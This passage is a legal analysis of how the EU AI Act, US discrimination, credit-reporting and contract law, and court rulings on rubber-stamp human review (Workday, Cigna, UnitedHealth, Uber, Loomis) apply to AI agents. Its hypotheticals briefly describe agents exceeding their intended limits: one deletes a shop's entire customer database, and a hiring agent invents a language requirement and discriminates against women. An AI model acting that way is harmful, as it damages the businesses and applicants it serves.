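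Osmond and Jego are right that an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do, and the Annex III classification mostly ignores them. A tool that ranks 300 people and an agent that refuses 288 of them fall under the same point of Annex III, while an agent that can delete an online shop's entire customer database may not fall under any. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but it is a list of uses, so a permission such as deleting data would fit awkwardly. The examples in *AI Agents Under EU Law* also classify agents by use. Processing invoices doesn't make a finance agent high-risk, but assessing whether people are creditworthy does.

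Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's duties fit agents badly because the Act assumes that a provider can define a system's limits at launch, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. Their main example is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for the right answer, and many agents' tasks don't have one.

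This is true of hiring, but it is equally true of a scoring tool, since nobody knows how the 288 refused applicants would have done in the job. The argument about consistency is weaker. Article 15 requires a system to stay accurate and robust throughout its life, but not to follow the same steps every time, so an agent could comply by reaching sound results through different routes. An agent that invites the same applicant in 14 runs out of 20 would have trouble complying because its results are inconsistent.

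Their better evidence comes from tests of an AI running a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved a lot since then, and running a vending machine is different from recruiting staff. But a provider that had tested the system only in Anthropic's office would have declared a level of performance that didn't hold at the *Journal*, and the Act relies heavily on what providers declare before they sell a system.

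*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It therefore also identifies a problem with how well the Act fits agents, though its view of the definition might suggest otherwise. If its conclusion is correct, the Act covers these agents and in effect forbids them. The two papers mainly differ over who should act. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change course, while *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to start by listing everything their agent can do, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects.

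### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Digital Omnibus's changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

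One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

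The Act exempts most systems placed on the market before a cut-off date from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The European Commission gave that date as 2 August 2026 in its May draft, though the delay would logically move it too. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and that could count as a significant design change.

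Several other parts of the Act already apply to agents. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ban on emotion recognition probably extends to job interviews, so an agent that interviews by voice shouldn't try to detect whether an applicant is nervous. It also shouldn't infer this from how she types, since the Commission counts typing patterns as biometric data. A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

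Since August 2026, the Act has also required systems that interact with people to be transparent, so an applicant interviewed by chat should learn that she is talking to a machine. Providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound got until 2 December to meet a separate duty to label that material. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the extra time didn't apply to the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

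The companies that make the underlying models also have duties. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". If it does, the company must follow stricter rules on managing that risk. Those rules apply to the model and don't require anyone to check whether a hiring agent treats applicants fairly.

Until December 2027, an employer in the EU can use the hiring agent without meeting the AI Act's human oversight requirements, though Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

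## Which laws apply to an agent whatever it is called?

The statutes discussed so far attach duties to a defined kind of software or decision. Most law instead applies because of what happened to somebody, or because of a relationship such as lender and borrower, whatever tools the parties used. An employer that invites men at twice the rate of women can break discrimination law whether it uses an agent, a scoring tool or no software at all. If its lawyers successfully argue that the hiring agent falls outside New York's definition, the employer avoids an audit and a notice, but it can still face a lawsuit over the same 288 refusals.

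### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in a federal court in California. He had applied for at least 80 to 100 jobs with employers he believed used Workday to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He claimed the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, including over 60% of the Fortune 500 according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), so a claim against it affects hiring at far more companies than a claim against one employer.

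Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Mobley was not applying to work for Workday, so he first argued that the company was an "employment agency". Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint but let him amend it, and he added a claim that Workday was the employers' agent.

"Agent" here is a much older legal term for a person or company that acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent does for someone selling a house. Under Mobley's theory, the agent was the company Workday, not its software. The federal statutes he relied on define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

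Lin accepted this theory on 12 July 2024. Epstein Becker Green explains that she relied on a 1984 appeal ruling under which an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is one of them. She turned down the employment-agency theory because Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it. She let his disparate impact claims proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone meant them to.

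The judge worried that without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for some deliberate discrimination. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a law firm's note on the ruling, describes her example of a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges and doesn't tell its customers. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, and without the agent theory the law would not cover the vendor.

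Lin also explained why the makers of spreadsheets and email programs would not be liable on the same grounds. Employers don't delegate responsibility to those tools, whereas Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". Part of the evidence was a rejection that reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Seyfarth points out, a simple rule set by the employer, such as a minimum qualification, could have produced the same email at the same hour.

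### Why delegation to an agent is easier to show

The hiring agent is less like a spreadsheet than anything Mobley described. It writes the criteria, chooses what to look up, asks the questions and sends the rejections. When it turns "German an advantage" into a requirement, it applies a rule that nobody at the employer chose, rather than applying the employer's criteria by rote. A vendor that runs such an agent for employers would struggle to argue that it only supplied a tool.

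The theory doesn't cover everyone involved. When an employer builds its own agent, there is no vendor to share liability, and discrimination law applies directly to the employer. The company that trained the underlying language model looks more like the maker of the email program, because no one asked it to do any hiring.

The theory matters to applicants partly because a larger number of decisions makes it easier to rule out chance. In the earlier audit example, the agent invited women at half the rate of men. That is well below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb, but with only 12 invitations the gap could easily be chance. If the same agent filled 100 similar vacancies and invited 800 men and 400 women, chance would no longer be a serious explanation. A single employer may never fill that many posts, but a vendor's customers together do.

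### Where the case stands

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, over Workday's objection that its system couldn't reject anyone without the employer's participation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, stresses that the standard at this stage is lenient because the judge looks mainly at what the complaint alleges. It adds that employers can normally try to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

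The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn from this kind of claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, had supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance the commission cited has since been deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order didn't repeal the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims.

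They have mostly done well so far. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she disagreed because, under Californian precedent, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. This may be the most important ruling in the case for a vendor of AI agents, since it removes the excuse that every employer made its own choices.

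The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the group pursuing the age claim. In the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

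A vendor of hiring agents could not easily repeat Workday's claim that recruiters make the decisions. But it would have a stronger argument about variation than Workday, because every employer gives its agent a different goal and the agent may take different steps for each applicant. A court might therefore doubt that thousands of refusals came from one common practice. The plaintiffs could answer that all the agents used the same model, but they would need statistics to show that the model affected the outcomes.

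### A 1970 law and a file on an applicant

A second lawsuit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and doesn't depend on discrimination. Two job applicants filed it in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores applicants. Congress passed the FCRA in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people. During the debates over the act, a member of Congress worried about lives reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

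Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, adds its own inferences, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for likely success in the job. They say employers often discard low scorers before a person looks at them. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She says nobody showed her a report or gave her a chance to correct it.

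The Act defines a "consumer report" in four parts:

- a communication of "any information", written, oral or otherwise
- by a consumer reporting agency, which is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, in order to supply such reports to third parties
- bearing on matters such as a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living"
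- used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding whether someone is eligible for credit, insurance or employment

The hiring agent's file on an applicant easily meets the first, third and fourth parts. "Any information" covers a score, a page of prose with no score, and a purely factual file. The page of prose could fall outside New York's law, and Colorado's new Act probably excludes the factual file. The report need only serve as "a factor", so the recruiter's involvement doesn't help the employer.

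The second part is harder to apply. If the employer runs the agent itself, no third party receives a report and the Act doesn't apply. If a vendor runs the agent and sends the employer files, the vendor closely resembles a traditional background-check company. Most products fall in between, and Eightfold bases its defence on this part. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). It added in July that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs allege the opposite, citing Eightfold's marketing and privacy policy.

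Eightfold can also cite *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), a case about software that had wrongly indicated to lenders that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The appeals court that covers California held that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that licensed the software to them, was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders used the program to assemble and evaluate the information. That reasoning depends on somebody at the lender operating a tool. It is less convincing for an agent that decides for itself whom to look up and where, especially one that runs on the vendor's computers and uses the vendor's data.

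The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the plaintiffs' side in 2024 guidance, which said that a company could be covered if it produced scores from public data or other employers' data. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September.

TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that legislators should settle the matter, not judges stretching an old law. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the second part of the definition, since Congress was not thinking of software that employers connect to their own systems. It is not very persuasive for the other parts, which Congress deliberately wrote broadly.

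If the Act did apply, the employer would have to tell applicants on a separate page that it was obtaining a report, and get their permission. Before refusing an applicant because of the report, it would have to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The applicant whom the agent confused with a namesake would then see the dismissal for theft while she could still dispute it. An agent that sends 288 refusals as soon as somebody approves the batch leaves no time for this, so the employer would have to add a pause. Damages for a wilful violation run from $100 to $1,000, so one violation against each of the 300 applicants would come to between $30,000 and $300,000.

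### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders have a clearer duty to give reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle a rejected loan applicant to the specific principal reasons for the denial. The lender must normally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a denial notice must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation's express terms, it is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

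The duty to give reasons arises from the refusal, whether a bank clerk, a scoring tool or an agent made the decision. Suppose a lender's agent reads an applicant's bank statements, finds that she changed jobs twice in a year and refuses her. The lender has to give the job changes as a reason if they were one, even if she would find the connection puzzling. It can't substitute a more respectable reason from a standard form. As under European law, the lender needs a record made at the time of the decision.

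Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Regulation B also covers businesses that apply for credit, although larger ones have to ask for the reasons for a refusal. No general federal law in the United States gives job applicants the reasons they were refused. If AI agents refused the same woman a car loan and a job, she could find out the reasons only for the loan refusal.

### Purchases, promises and deleted records

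An agent also does many things that aren't decisions about a person. Suppose the hiring agent orders 300 background checks from a supplier's website at $40 each. Contract law applies to the $12,000 bill, not any automated-decision law.

American contract law has had rules for this since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from that year that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. A federal statute from 2000 takes the same approach, provided the law attributes the program's action to the person who would be bound. The employer therefore probably has to pay for the checks.

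The drafters expected something like today's agents, which is rare for an old law. In their commentary, they assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its programming, but predicted that AI might one day let programs learn and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

The model law lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. It gives the company no matching right to undo its agent's errors, so the employer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That usually requires the other side to have known, or had reason to know, that something was wrong.

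In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs on both sides had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. Because the programs did only what their code determined, the majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. It did not find that he had the knowledge needed to undo the trades. Nobody writes an AI agent's price into its code, so a court would have to change this test to apply it to an agent.

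In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The man had asked about discounted fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded the man C$812.02, including interest and fees.

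The decision binds no other court. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It didn't hold that a company must honour everything its software promises, though people sometimes read it that way. If the hiring agent tells an applicant in a chat interview that the job is fully remote, and she turns down another offer as a result, she could bring a similar claim. The employer could try to show that it had tested the agent properly, but blaming the agent would be unlikely to work.

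California has since written part of this into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI is broad and contains no list of scores and recommendations, so it almost certainly includes agents. Connecticut's SB5 has a narrower rule that stops employers from using automation as a defence to discrimination claims.

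AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new duty. If an agent deletes an online shop's entire customer database, the shop still has to prove that the vendor was careless or broke its contract, and the vendor can still argue that the damage was unforeseeable or partly the shop's fault. Vendors could use foreseeability to bring back some of the banned argument, because "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is close to "the agent did this by itself". Courts will have to decide how to separate the two. A vendor that gave an agent permission to delete records can't very plausibly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

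Contracts may matter more than either argument. Epstein Becker Green warns employers about agreements in which vendors limit their liability to the subscription fees and promise nothing about legal compliance. Under such an agreement, a shop that pays $500 a month for an agent might recover only a few thousand dollars if it lost a database worth millions. The shop's customers never agreed to that limit, but they would need a legal claim of their own to recover anything.

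### Is general law enough?

Some lawyers think technology rarely needs special rules. In a classic 1996 lecture, the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, he argued, but lawyers understand them better through the general rules on sales, injuries and licences. Bloomberg Government makes a similar point about hiring in an April 2026 article on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), whose duties can apply whether a recruiter, a set of rules or a machine-learning model makes the decision.

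The history of New York's law gives some support to those who would rely on general law. Employers could avoid the audit by deciding that their software fell outside the statute's definition, and few published one. Mobley's lawyers never had to prove that Workday's software "issues simplified output", and thousands of people have joined the case. Patients suing American health insurers over automated refusals have also been able to rely on the wording of their policies. General law applies too when agents buy things, make promises or delete files, which the automated-decision statutes mostly don't cover.

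But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and only if the person affected suspects something. In its latest filings, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also says that applicants described the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, many people joined a lawsuit about software that may never have scored them. If the law had required employers to tell applicants about the software beforehand, they would have known years ago whether it was used on them.

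General law doesn't require a bias audit either, but it gives employers a reason to do one and may help them keep the results private. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case held that legal privilege can protect some bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, though not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. In New York, by contrast, an employer that admits the bias audit law applies has to publish a summary of its audit.

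Explanations are patchy, as the car loan shows. The FCRA entitles people to a copy of the report but not to an explanation of how the employer used it. None of these laws entitles a refused applicant to have a human reconsider her case, although European law does, and so does Colorado's new Act, within limits.

American discrimination law hardly covers mistakes that affect all groups equally. If the agent rejects a good applicant because it misread the job advertisement, and the error is equally common regardless of sex, age or ethnicity, the applicant has no discrimination claim. A private employer in the United States can generally reject someone for a mistaken reason. Unless the FCRA or a newer statute applies, the applicant has no right to learn about the mistake, and the employer has no duty to correct it.

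## How have courts treated a human who only signs?

California's privacy rules and Article 22 of the GDPR don't apply when a person takes a real part in the decision, so employers may be tempted to have someone sign without really examining the case. This is called nominal review, and lawyers also call it rubber-stamping.

As of 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a person who approved an AI agent's work, but courts have dealt with people who signed off on the results of older software. Some of these rulings settled a dispute. Others, including the two American health insurance cases below, only let a lawsuit continue, and in making that decision the judge assumed that most of what the patients alleged was true.

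### Uber's fraud reviewers

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a claim by British and Portuguese drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialist staff then investigated and two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone. The drivers couldn't show otherwise, so the court accepted Uber's explanation and held that the deactivations were not solely automated decisions under Article 22.

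On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about some of the dismissals. It found that the human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the drivers' lawyers practises. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud without any personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. BDK Advokati, a law firm, notes in *Uber judgment* that Uber had also told them the decision was final and they could not get their accounts back. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

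The Court of Appeal required more proof from Uber than the District Court had, although Article 22 and Uber's basic account were the same in both rulings. The District Court accepted Uber's description of a process that involved people. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what those people had done about these particular drivers, and it expected Uber to supply it because only Uber had it. Colorado's presumption about human reviewers follows much the same logic.

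The appeal ruling therefore establishes only that Uber failed to show the reviewers had done enough, not that they ignored the files. A dated note for each driver, recording what the reviewer checked and why she believed the accusation, might have changed the result.

The drivers mainly won the information they had requested about the decisions. The Court of Appeal also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold what they needed to understand an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports.

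People sometimes confuse these rulings with an April 2021 Amsterdam order to give Uber drivers their accounts back, described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers won that case by default because Uber hadn't appeared to defend itself, so the judgment gives little guidance on what counts as human review.

The District Court also ruled on the ride-hailing company Ola in March 2021. Ola's software flagged trips as invalid and deducted money from the drivers' earnings, with no person involved. The court held that this was an automated decision under Article 22 and that Ola had to explain the main criteria. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to such decisions.

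In 2021, Article 22 protected a driver who lost part of a fare but not one who lost his livelihood, because Uber said that people had looked at his case. The Court of Appeal largely removed this inconsistency and also found for the drivers in their appeal against Ola.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News's account of the report.

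Several patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 over its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. They allege that the software picks out treatments that don't match preset criteria, and that a doctor then rejects them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file.

Cigna's policies stated that medical necessity decisions are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, even by the patients' account, doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Insurers often have some freedom to interpret their own plans. Drozd assumed that Cigna had as much as the law allows, but still held that the words can't mean that an algorithm may decide "so long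 as a medical director pushes the button".

The patients also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna gave the same answer, and Drozd again disagreed. He reasoned that if doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

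The statute matters because an insurer can rewrite its policies. Drozd pointed out that Californians can no longer buy cheaper insurance that lets "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional decide what is medically necessary. He used this to explain why federal employee-benefits law, which overrides many state laws, does not override this one.

None of this required Drozd to decide what kind of software PxDx is. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm." That denial might help under a law that covers only certain kinds of software, but the policy and the statute both depend on who made the decision. An insurer that replaced PxDx with an agent would face the same question.

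The 1.2-second average is still an allegation. Cigna has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works. It may also be able to argue that some claims need very little time, such as those for a test that the policy plainly never covers for the patient's diagnosis. But an average over a batch doesn't show that a doctor looked at any one claim for even a second.

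The ruling wasn't a complete victory for the patients either. Cigna's medical officer, Julie Kessel, swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that three of the six patients had no such letter on file. Those three had no evidence to contradict her, so Drozd dismissed the parts of their case that depended on PxDx. Some claims by a fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, were too late. He had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article.

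All six also lost their claim for the unpaid benefits, at least as they had pleaded it, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Even if nobody reviewed a claim properly, the insurer may not have owed the money. A refused job applicant would have the same problem, since a careful recruiter might have refused her too.

The case has moved slowly since then. One more patient left it in August 2026, under a *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), so only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain as named plaintiffs. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from the same month, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and proposed that the patients ask on 29 October to represent a wider class. The court's existing timetable sets the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar class action about PxDx is under way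 in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and staff who could not disagree

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns software that gives a recommendation. The program, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care she will need after leaving hospital, such as how many days in a nursing facility. Patients and the families of patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth cut off care based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement.

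The plaintiffs' main complaint about the reviewers is that they lacked authority, not that they worked too fast. They allege that UnitedHealth threatened to fire employees who didn't follow the program's rigid criteria. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports the allegation that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the program, whether or not the patients needed more care. If that is true, a nurse could have spent an hour on each file and still been unable to change the decision.

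In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case continue. The patients had private plans under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and federal law displaced five of their seven claims. The other two depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without applying the Medicare rules.

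This is a narrower basis than the Cigna patients have. Without that sentence, these two claims would probably have failed too. A state statute like California's would not have helped, because federal law would have displaced it.

The patients also allege that more than 90% of the refusals are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth denies. Such a figure would be good evidence that the first reviewers missed a lot of mistakes, but it would not mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. If the insurer refused 1,000 claims, only the ten patients with the strongest cases appealed, and nine of them won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but we would still know hardly anything about the other 990 refusals.

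Tunheim didn't require the patients to finish the four levels of Medicare appeals before suing. They had alleged that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new refusals and paid the few claims that neared the final level, so that no case reached a court. The decision could matter outside health insurance, because a right to human review does little to protect people if the company can send the same refusal again the next day.

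The court has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce evidence about its reviewers. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told the company to hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- performance reviews, pay incentives and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care, including medical directors, back to November 2017
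- records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program

Elkins didn't order UnitedHealth to produce the source code, the data or the program's rules. That was sensible in a dispute about nominal review, because a manager's emails about staff who disagree too often would reveal more than the code. Elkins also cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but other things may have changed that year. She also left open whether the program makes coverage decisions at all.

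ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports the position of Optum, UnitedHealth's sister company, that nH Predict supports care and physicians decide on coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies almost all of the allegations about the program. It also adds a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over terms that a regulator has approved.

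The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the patients' request to represent a class and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Elkins extended one deadline in September and invited proposals on the others, so these dates may now be later.

### A judge and a job counsellor with the final say

Courts have sometimes accepted that the human made the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. The sentencing judge had received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he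 refused probation.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set limits. A judge may consider a risk score but can't use it to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings, including one that the scores are based on groups, not the individual.

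This was a final ruling on Loomis's appeal, so it carries more weight than the insurance rulings. However, the evidence about the human's role was partly the judge's own later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. He may well have been right, but a judge who has already seen "high risk" can't easily know what he would have thought without it.

*Loomis* doesn't help the recruiter who approves a batch, though employers may want to cite it for the idea that software can advise as long as a person decides. The sentencing judge in that case read a full report on one man, heard lawyers for both sides and gave his reasons in open court. He could also depart from the score without asking anybody.

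In Austria's job-centre case, a court looked only at what a reviewer was supposed to do. The public employment service, AMS, planned to use software that estimated each unemployed person's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups. A person's group affected what help they would get, but a counsellor could change the group. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its full launch.

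That December, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It accepted that the counsellors would make the final decision, largely because AMS had instructed them to treat the result as a second opinion. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and it sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether it did.

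As in the Uber litigation, the first court trusted the organisation's description of its reviewers, and a higher court wanted to know how much the reviewers really contributed. The Austrian ruling didn't find that the counsellors were rubber-stamping, and there was little practice to examine because the system had not fully launched.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax official had generated by entering some details into a computer template and hadn't checked before it went out. In the letter, the tax office appeared to accept a single payment of about A$839,000, described as including interest, for Mr Pintarich's large tax debt. He paid on time, but the tax office then asked for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

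The judges agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as some outward sign of it. The letter was an outward sign, but the official had not reached the conclusion it contained, so there was no decision and Pintarich couldn't hold the tax office to the letter. Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt now that computers do much of this work.

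*Pintarich* gives some support to the argument that software never makes a "decision". It is almost the reverse of *SCHUFA*, where a calculation alone counted as one.

Suppose an Australian public agency uses the hiring agent, and an official releases the batch without thinking about any of the applicants. On the majority's reasoning, the agency may not have made 288 decisions to refuse people. An unsuccessful applicant might therefore have no decision to ask a court to review, and might do better to complain that the agency had failed to make one. The 12 people with invitations would also be in a weak position if the agency later said the letters were a mistake.

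The ruling concerned only one power under tax law, and some Australian statutes provide that a computer's decision counts as the responsible official's own. It also seems a poor model for agents, because under it an organisation would benefit from its staff paying no attention. In the Dutch and American cases, an absent reviewer counts against the organisation.

### What the official knew when she signed

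British public law has a test that fits agents rather well, although no court appears to have applied it to AI. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

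*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) describes this as a long-recognised duty of inquiry, which requires decision-makers to acquaint themselves with the relevant information. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson extends the duty to software. It warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where an important input came from, or why that input is relevant and reliable.

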